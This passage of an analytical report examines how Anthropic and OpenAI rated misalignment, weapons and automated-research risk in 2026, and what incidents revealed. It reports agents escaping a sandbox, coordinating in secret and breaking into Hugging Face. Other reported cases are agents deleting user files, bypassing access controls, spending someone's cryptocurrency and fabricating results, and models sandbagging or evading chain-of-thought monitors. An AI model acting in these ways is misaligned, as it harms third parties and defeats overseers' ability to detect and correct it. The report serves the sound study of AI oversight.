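Mowshowitz likes the definition but thinks the threat model is too narrow, because recent failures at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm. An AI that carelessly started many other agents could do great damage without any misaligned computation.

### The February argument for "very low"

Anthropic's argument concerned Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The company was most worried about a coherent misaligned goal, meaning a dangerous aim that the model pursues consistently across many situations while trying to keep it hidden. It gave three reasons to think that Opus 4.6 had no such goal, and considered none of them sufficient alone:

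- Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to develop one.
- A broad assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of one.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from such an assessment.

Anthropic added that ambitious sabotage would be very difficult under its monitoring and security because the model has limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out long, complex plans. METR (2026), which reviewed the argument, describes all four claims as general ones that weigh against every route to sabotage. Anthropic then names further mitigating factors for each route.

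#### Why training was unlikely to produce a dangerous goal

Anthropic began with its experience of earlier models. Many people had used Opus 4.5, sometimes for important work, and a model with a dangerous goal would probably have shown warning signs. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and abilities, so it was probably similar in this respect too. Anthropic admits that this argument works only if the previous model is not dramatically weaker, so it can't cover all future models. The argument also can't rule out a model that never risks being caught and behaves well for months after release. Anthropic considers that very unlikely because it would expect earlier models to fail more clumsily first.

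Anthropic also looked at what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so tasks that reward gaining power could produce a model that seeks it. Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to examine the code for each practice environment and rate this danger from 0 to 100. The check failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. These scores are hard to interpret because the scale has no outside reference point, and Anthropic introduced it as a way to quantify its researchers' intuition. The judge and the model being trained are also both Claude models, so they could share a blind spot.

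Experiments with "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave, give some independent support. Small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Models that had learned to lie about certain facts usually admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers had to add intensive training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden objective. These results suggest that a well-hidden goal is unlikely to appear by accident, but most of the models tested were much weaker than Opus 4.6.

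#### What the assessment found

The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use, outside testing and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal activity. It found no coherent dangerous goal in Opus 4.6, but the model sometimes sent emails without permission, aggressively collected login tokens and made up results when a software tool failed. In some tests where it operated a computer, it knowingly gave small amounts of help to people pursuing serious crimes, including work on chemical weapons.

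Anthropic attributed most of these incidents to overeagerness to finish the assigned task. That reading is reasonable because the model made no apparent attempt to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. But the incidents also show that the model would cross a boundary when a task gave it a reason to, so how reassuring they are depends on which tasks people give it next.

Anthropic also reported a more direct sign that the assessment misses some behaviour. In Vending-Bench 2, a test not designed to measure alignment, the company saw mildly concerning behaviour that it would not have expected from its main results.

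#### Whether the model could hide a goal

A clean assessment is good evidence only if a model with a dangerous goal would have failed it. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 with such a goal would have failed, because it was unreliable on complex tasks and poor at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. However, it was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when testers told it to. Anthropic found this concerning but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions.

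The argument is weaker for context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. Testers can't try every situation, and Anthropic assumed that Opus 4.6 might have rare faults of this kind that nobody had found. For such faults, the "very low" rating depended on the safeguards and on the model's limited ability to get past them.

### A better-behaved model with a higher risk

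Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but in April it rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company splits misalignment risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6, worked with less supervision and was better at getting round restrictions. In a hypothetical case, if a new model made half as many harmful attempts as the old one but each was four times as likely to succeed, the risk would double.

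Anthropic also gave less weight to the good record of earlier models, because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. During development it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable ones.

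Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", a sentence that the safety research group Redwood Research quotes at the start of a critique. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from tests, and in February the company had explicitly left room for faults it had not discovered. Redwood Research considers models at this level unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before any assessment. If that is right, the low rating could be correct even though the assessment proved less than Anthropic claimed.

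### How the August report breaks down the risk

The August report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and describes as slightly more capable overall. It starts with the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after safeguards are applied. It then excludes deliberately engineered misalignment and harm by routes other than the eight listed, and argues separately that both risks are low.

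What remains is "covered risk", which has three parts. Some misalignment is already known. The rest is unknown and severe, and it is either pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that its triggers are narrow enough for testers to miss. For each part, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

risk = (probability that the misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent).

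Anthropic gives verbal estimates instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely is it? | How much harm would it cause? | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has seen examples | Little catastrophic harm | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate estimate | Low once its likelihood is included, with less confidence | Likely |

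As Mowshowitz points out, the formula is true by definition, so it can't show that the risk is small. It is useful because it shows where each judgement enters. Most of the judgements depend on the claim that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

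Some invented numbers show why that matters so much. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability and safeguards would fail to prevent half of the harm. The product is 0.005, leaving out the amount of harm. Now suppose the model is good at hiding. Its clean record would mean less, so the probability might be 10%, and safeguards might fail to prevent 90% of the harm. The product would be 0.09, which is 18 times as high, because one mistaken assumption has changed both factors. If there is a 10% chance that the model is good at hiding, the overall figure is

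0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0135.

Two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities.

#### The argument that safeguards would work

In its case for its safeguards against most known or context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause catastrophic harm. It also argues that many of those attempts would happen where the company could monitor them, that the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then act.

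The argument that misbehaviour would be detected is strong when the misbehaviour is repeated. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, Anthropic would catch at least one of 30 attempts about 96% of the time. With five attempts, that falls to 41%. The argument also fails if the attempts are concentrated where nobody is looking, or if the damage is done before anyone reacts. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible harm separately, including a model copying itself out of the company, and argues that it would probably detect and deal with that too.

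Mowshowitz finds this part unconvincing because monitoring already picks up many small violations that Anthropic tolerates, and the start of something serious might look just like them. Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to stop pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, since the same monitoring would already have failed to notice it. Anthropic makes only a weak claim here and relies mostly on such misalignment being unlikely.

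### Why the rating rose to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's first rating for misalignment in the company's pilot report. The rating stayed at some version of "very low" for most of a year.

| Date | Main models covered | Rating for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
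| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In June, Anthropic kept its "very low" rating for misalignment even though the general release of Fable 5 had created new ways for harm to arise. In August, it chose "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating. Its system card for Fable 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The incidents in those tests raised the misalignment rating because AI agents had acted on real systems without anyone's instruction.

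An assessor can raise a rating without contradiction while still finding the argument for the lower one convincing, if they now trust that argument less. In the example above, if the chance that the model is good at hiding rises from 10% to 20%, the overall figure rises from 0.0135 to 0.022, an increase of more than 60%, even though the estimates for each case stay the same.

The incidents gave Anthropic a specific reason for less trust, because much of its case has the form "if something were wrong, we would have noticed". The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. When Anthropic published the August report, it also had not reviewed the transcripts of another incident, which happened during testing of Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute, so its claim that known misalignment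 is fairly harmless did not yet take all the known cases into account.

Anthropic's "very low" rating for misalignment may have been too low from the start, even on the company's own terms. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one part of it. The arguments could support "very low" for covered risk, but not for misalignment as a whole. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

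The change has had little visible practical effect. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing its AI development overall. The company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the following month, with the risk still rated "low".

### Astra's behaviour and its less readable reasoning

According to the AI news outlet Transformer, OpenAI also relies on Astra's underlying alignment, which it calls "the main lever" for avoiding harm, and treats monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional safeguard.

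#### Fewer violations

One of OpenAI's tests recreates the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model oversteps its limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped them in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in practice, and that Astra never did.

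Chance can't explain a difference that large. Twenty runs without a violation would put Astra's rate below about 14% at 95% confidence. The result's implications for other situations are less clear, because OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about and had strong reason to correct.

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its account of these tests. It explained how the honeypot test, which gives a model an apparent chance to break the rules, relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also identified which tests it had created after training. These later tests are better evidence of how the model will behave in new situations, because Astra can't have been trained on them. OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the failures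 that remain, the limits of monitoring and the findings on evaluation awareness.

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, comes closer to ordinary use. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor notices 80% of the cases, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and the monitor notices half. Flags would fall from 80 to 40, although misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. (These numbers are invented.)

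#### Harder to monitor

The possibility is real because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

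The good results are still useful evidence. An attempt to break into a system appears in the model's actions even if its reasoning doesn't mention it, so the test based on the Hugging Face incident is less exposed to this problem than the count of flags, at least if the monitor in the simulation relied partly on the model's reasoning. OpenAI also stresses that Astra evaded monitors mainly when instructed to, and that OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

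A similar ambiguity affects OpenAI's measure of what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company can count only the cases that appear in the chain of thought, so a model would get the same score whether it stopped thinking about its graders or only stopped writing about them. In the September revision, OpenAI renamed the measure "verbalized metagaming" to make this limit clear, and removed a chart comparing models.

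#### Why sandbagging affects the other ratings

Transformer reports OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. That is one researcher's suspicion, but the company's tests could not easily confirm it or rule it out.

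Sandbagging would also affect capability ratings. OpenAI rates Astra below High for self-improvement partly because of its score on a debugging test. If Astra can underperform without being noticed, the score is good evidence of a limit on its ability only when it was trying, so the capability rating also depends on a judgement about its behaviour.

Anthropic trusts its tests of behaviour partly because its models do badly on other tests, which measure how well they can hide things. But a model that was good at hiding things might fail those tests deliberately, so their results are only reliable if the model takes them honestly. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this problem when they warned of "some potential for misaligned models to lead us to false conclusions" about how well monitoring works. Developers therefore need evidence that a model can't easily influence, such as the record of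 earlier models that were too weak to hide much.

### When a system recognises the test

Clean test results can still be useful evidence despite evaluation awareness. How much the awareness weakens them depends on how common the bad behaviour would otherwise be. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in one in five of the rest. It would fail 2% of tests overall, and its chance of passing all 300 of a set of independent tests would be only 0.2% (0.98³⁰⁰). A clean record on those tests would therefore be strong evidence that a model doesn't behave this way.

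Now suppose it misbehaves in only one in 1,000 of the tests it fails to recognise. It would get through all 300 about 97% of the time, so a clean record would hardly count against this possibility. Catastrophic sabotage is more likely to resemble the second case, because a model might attempt it only when the opportunity was good and the risk of getting caught was small. (Again, all the figures are invented.)

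The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed Anthropic models in scenarios where they could sabotage safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously, and both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models. But all the models tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to, so the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests. It also noted that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

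A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it. A developer can check whether it does by keeping the task the same and changing whether it appears to be a test. Anthropic did something like this with an experimental version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to pursue high scores. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, this model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the researchers presented them as a test for cheating, and it often gave that explanation in its reasoning. The same change made no significant difference to the model before this training.

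The experiment helps explain a disagreement about Anthropic's argument. The company thinks evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments, and it has evidence that the effects on its ordinary models are modest. In February, for example, it found that awareness had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6, mainly on the model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine the assessments much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. This case matters because the assessments are meant to detect such models. The experimental Opus 4.8 suggests that a model with a worse goal can react to a test quite differently from a normal one.

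A model can also cause harm directly if it mistakes a real situation for a test. The letter from Casar's office quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5, while acting on real systems, "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The model had correctly worked out that its action would be an attack if the environment were real. Frequent testing may teach models that apparent emergencies are usually staged, which makes it less certain that they will behave well in real ones.

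#### What developers can do about it

One answer is to make tests more realistic. In earlier work, UK AISI improved the software in which it runs its scenarios, and models could then no longer reliably distinguish real tasks from ordinary tasks run inside that software. They could still identify the alignment tests because the tasks themselves looked suspicious. That is harder to fix, because a good opportunity for sabotage is unusual by nature, and a test without one wouldn't show what the model does when it has the chance.

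Anthropic also relies on evidence from outside the tests. It monitors how its staff use a model, and for Opus 4.6 it studied conversations that a pilot group of outside users had agreed to share. A model has less reason to suspect a test during ordinary work, but such work contains few chances to do something catastrophic. Interpretability could help with both problems, since researchers might see a dangerous intention that the model didn't act on or write down. In February, however, Anthropic described its work of this kind as exploratory.

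*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), argues that many studies of deception and similar behaviour read too much into what models do, because the concepts are vague, the datasets are fragile and researchers seldom intervene to find out what caused the behaviour. It calls for stronger evidence before anyone bases decisions about release or regulation on such studies. Its warning applies to reassuring results as well as alarming ones. A model that declines to sabotage a research project may be trustworthy, may have recognised the test, or may not have noticed the opportunity. An assessor who wants to use the result to support a low rating has to find out which.

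## What use and incidents reveal about earlier ratings

People who use an AI system for real work give it tasks, tools and opportunities that it didn't have in testing. If the system misbehaves during this use, its developer may learn that an earlier rating was wrong. The developer learns less from an absence of known incidents, especially if nobody was monitoring the system closely.

### Real conditions and large numbers

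Wide use reveals failures that are too rare for most tests to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took past conversations with its previous model, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a test of 1,000 replies has a 92% chance of containing no violations, while ten million replies would contain about 860.

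These forecasts are fairly accurate for harms OpenAI already knows how to label. When OpenAI checked the method against the previous model's actual record, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.2. But a single new reply can't show what a model does during hours of work on someone's computer.

OpenAI tested one such danger separately and found that Sol was strong at not overwriting users' changes. Three days after the system card came out, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reported that Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases without consent. The entry was partly written by AI and based on press coverage. Both findings can be true, because a mistake too rare to affect a test score can still destroy somebody's data every day when many people use the model. The deletions did not contradict Sol's ratings, because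 lost files are far less serious than the severe harms in OpenAI's categories.

Real use can also show that a threat model has the wrong emphasis. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) argued that the danger from AI-written exploits gets too much attention. It saw a greater risk in AI helping attackers throughout an attack, letting them work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A cybersecurity rating based mainly on exploit tests would miss much of that risk.

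### The Hugging Face incident

A major incident occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which can use tools and act on their own, inside isolated computers called sandboxes.

OpenAI's technical report describes a series of actions that nobody had told the agents to take. They found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material about their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied private data.

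METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and was able to redact non-public information. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

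An ordinary behavioural test, such as one that gives a single agent a solvable problem, would not have combined the conditions that led to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they could reason, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

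#### The models and their ratings

An internal research model, comparable in scale to Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never intended to release it, and the technical report gives no risk category for it.

The other model was Sol, which OpenAI rated High but not Critical for cybersecurity. The company published that rating on 9 July, the day after its agents reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI explained that Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

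Sol's part in the incident is mostly consistent with a High rating. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the research model had already used, ran code on another Hugging Face server, and failed when it tried to get further. The research model is much harder to place below Critical, because OpenAI concluded that its agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of its Critical threshold. Nolan (2026) reported this concern four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*.

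The incident also showed a limit of rating models one at a time. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that gave the others information. A model that falls below a threshold when it works alone could exceed it when hundreds of copies share what they learn.

#### Why the safeguards did not apply

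OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development only for models rated Critical. The company had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test to measure the models' full ability, which left the sandbox as the main barrier.

OpenAI's products already had two other protections that were not running during the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software of its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer that customers can use would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

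A company tests a model to find out its category, but the category determines how securely the company has to contain the model. The company will therefore first test a Critical model under the rules for a less dangerous one, unless it treats the model as Critical until it has the results.

Staff also had several chances to act earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that it could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the software service. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had been coordinating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

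OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A repeat of this incident would therefore be easier to catch than a new one.

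#### Similar failures at Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office. Mowshowitz puts the number of test runs with unintended internet access at 141,006, and three of them led to intrusions into real systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its three cases to a configuration error by Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests.

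Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about two per 100,000, so a small sample would almost certainly have missed them. Even with all the runs on file, nobody noticed the intrusions until another company's incident prompted a search.

Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models have safeguards, including filters on what users send. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

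### The biological filters that were not running

Because Anthropic treats its strongest models as CB-1, its low rating for known chemical and biological weapons depends heavily on safeguards. If a filter is missing, one of the main reasons for the low rating no longer holds.

From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's records therefore showed no flagged requests from these platforms, as they would have if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. A routine test with a request that should have triggered the filters would have revealed that they were off.

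Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the kind of person described in CB-1. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

A small gap can matter a great deal if attackers know about it. If filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, 5% get through. If one attacker in 20 then finds a route with no filter, the share rises to almost 10% (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100%). The remaining danger has nearly doubled, although the filters work as well as before everywhere else. (These figures are invented.)

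#### What the later review could show

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

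The result for the 62 is reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts. The red-teaming sample is weaker evidence. None of the 30 showed misuse, but at 95% confidence, as many as about 35 of the 378 could still have involved it. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have been in that group, where dangerous questions were part of the job.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February 2026 rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so checking the rest of the argument more carefully would not have exposed the error.

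The revision therefore reflects what Anthropic learned about its controls more than any evidence of harm. The company also concluded that other, similar problems were more likely to exist, which is a reason to be less confident in every rating that depends on safeguards, including those for platforms where the filters were running. In a separate incident in April, a few contractors used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks.

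### OpenAI's list of incidents and the September pause

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had acted without authorisation. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September. By 16 October the list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

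In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI rated the incident's severity "critical", a label unrelated to the Critical capability category. In another case, a model from the Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete a task. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

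The hospital case also shows how training can make such behaviour more common. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct, although the agent had obtained the data without permission. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the behaviour and makes it more likely next time.

The list is good evidence that these failures happen but poor evidence of how often they do. Most of the cases date from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Later months look better, but some of their incidents may still be undiscovered. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should shorten the delay. The wider monitoring could also raise the number of known incidents even as the models' behaviour improves.

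The count is still harder to interpret because developers choose what to publish. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the company did not disclose this because it was "similar" to incidents it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar cases removes information readers need to judge how often they happen. Fortune (2026) later reported new data showing that the agents' activity had been more widespread than people believed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

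Outside catalogues have a similar limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many agents ran without trouble and how many incidents went unreported.

An incident can still justify action before anyone has worked out a rate. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause followed that incident rather than a change of category. Such a pause can begin as soon as staff recognise a problem, whereas a new rating may take weeks of testing. But somebody has to notice the incident and take it seriously, which had not happened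 in May and June.

### What a quiet record supports

After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, but only if the developer would have noticed every failure. If it notices only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes

3 / (n × d).

The table shows how many uses without a known failure it takes to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below a given level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Every failure noticed | 10% noticed | 0.2% noticed |
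|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 uses | 3 million | 150 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million | 15 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 30 billion | 1.5 trillion |

A developer whose system is used 10 million times a day could rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million within three days if it noticed every failure. It would need a month if it noticed 10% of failures, and about four years if it noticed 0.2%.

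*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that one of the company's monitors sampled only 0.2% of the internal traffic that included the cybersecurity incidents behind its higher misalignment rating. A failure that spans many requests is easier to catch. If a failure involved 50 requests and each was sampled independently, the monitor would have about a 10% chance of sampling at least one, and it would still have to detect the failure in what it sampled.

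People discover some failures through the damage they cause. At Anthropic, unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Staff might not have noticed if an agent had quietly copied files instead.

Even a record with no incidents is weak evidence about work that was monitored less closely. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on that kind of work and had paid less attention to research training and testing, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

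For biological weapons, ordinary conversations hardly count as trials, however many there are. The relevant number is how many people seriously try to build a weapon with the system's help. Imagine that 20 people a year do so, and that a dangerous model would give each a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of a year without an attack would still be 36% (0.95²⁰). If an assessor began with a 20% probability that the model was dangerous, a quiet year would lower it to about 8%, even on the assumption that every successful attack would come to light. With the costs in the earlier example, that is still too high for the lower category. Three quiet years would bring the probability down to about 1%. (All these inputs are invented.)

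Few models stay in use for three years without a stronger successor, so a record that long would have to combine many models. The older ones would count only if they had been about as capable as the newest. The same doubt about who was trying to build a weapon applies to the contractors' 133 million exchanges. If none of the 50,000 people wanted to build one, eleven months without a known attack is no evidence of what would have happened if someone had.

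## Outside review of the rating for automated AI research

A lack of known incidents is weak evidence about weapons but can be stronger evidence about research. If a model had automated a whole field of science, its users would probably have announced the results. METR relied partly on this reasoning when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 rating for automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this.

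### How the verdict became less certain

Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. The company has reworded the threshold several times, and in April 2026 it clarified that the pace refers to AI systems' overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's staff could become twice as productive without the company reaching the threshold. In the earlier example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total advance. If researchers worked twice as fast, efficiency might grow ninefold, but computing power would still only triple, so the total advance would be 27-fold (3 × 9). That equals one and a half normal years of progress, because 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27.

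When Anthropic rated Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it used a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and judged that both models were below it. On 10 February 2026, though, it admitted that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Under its policy, Anthropic had to write a case about the risk of sabotage only for a model above the threshold. But it no longer wanted to rely on the rating alone, so it had promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

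In its risk report that month, Anthropic rated the danger from automated research "very low", based on this evidence about Opus 4.6:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software engineering problems | Solved 21.24 on average |
| Improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Small versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.613, above the mark of 0.6 |
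| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the entry-level threshold, by Anthropic's account |
| Trend in capability over the past year | Fairly steady, though Anthropic had low confidence in this |

A score below 0.6 on the research projects would have helped Anthropic rule out an entry-level researcher's ability, but Opus 4.6 scored higher. It was also close to the top score on the other set of research tasks, so the verdict depended mainly on the survey. Respondents thought the model could not manage vague, week-long tasks and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. Their median estimate of their productivity gain from using it was 100%, but estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests they were not all measuring the same thing.

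#### Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic judged that its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold either, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The quotation appears in a Hacker News discussion of the model's system card, started by the user andsoitis. Anthropic's main reason was that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company conceded that this was hard to show others, because the model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to be a test.

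Anthropic also used its index of general capability to check whether the pace of progress had changed. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of that part of the system card, the new rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend. Most of this range is above two. The bend came with a single new model and might have been a one-off jump, but the verdict on this measure depended largely on what had caused the acceleration. Outsiders can see that models have improved faster, but they can't easily tell whether AI assistance, more computing power or a good human idea was responsible.

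The same summary lists some of the model's shortcomings as a researcher. In one case, the model ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a chance high score as a new best result. That is a serious fault in a scientist, but other software might be able to catch it.

#### The August report

By August, Anthropic had a harder test, CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes. A model has to find the root causes of problems that arose inside Anthropic and that somebody had solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. It estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

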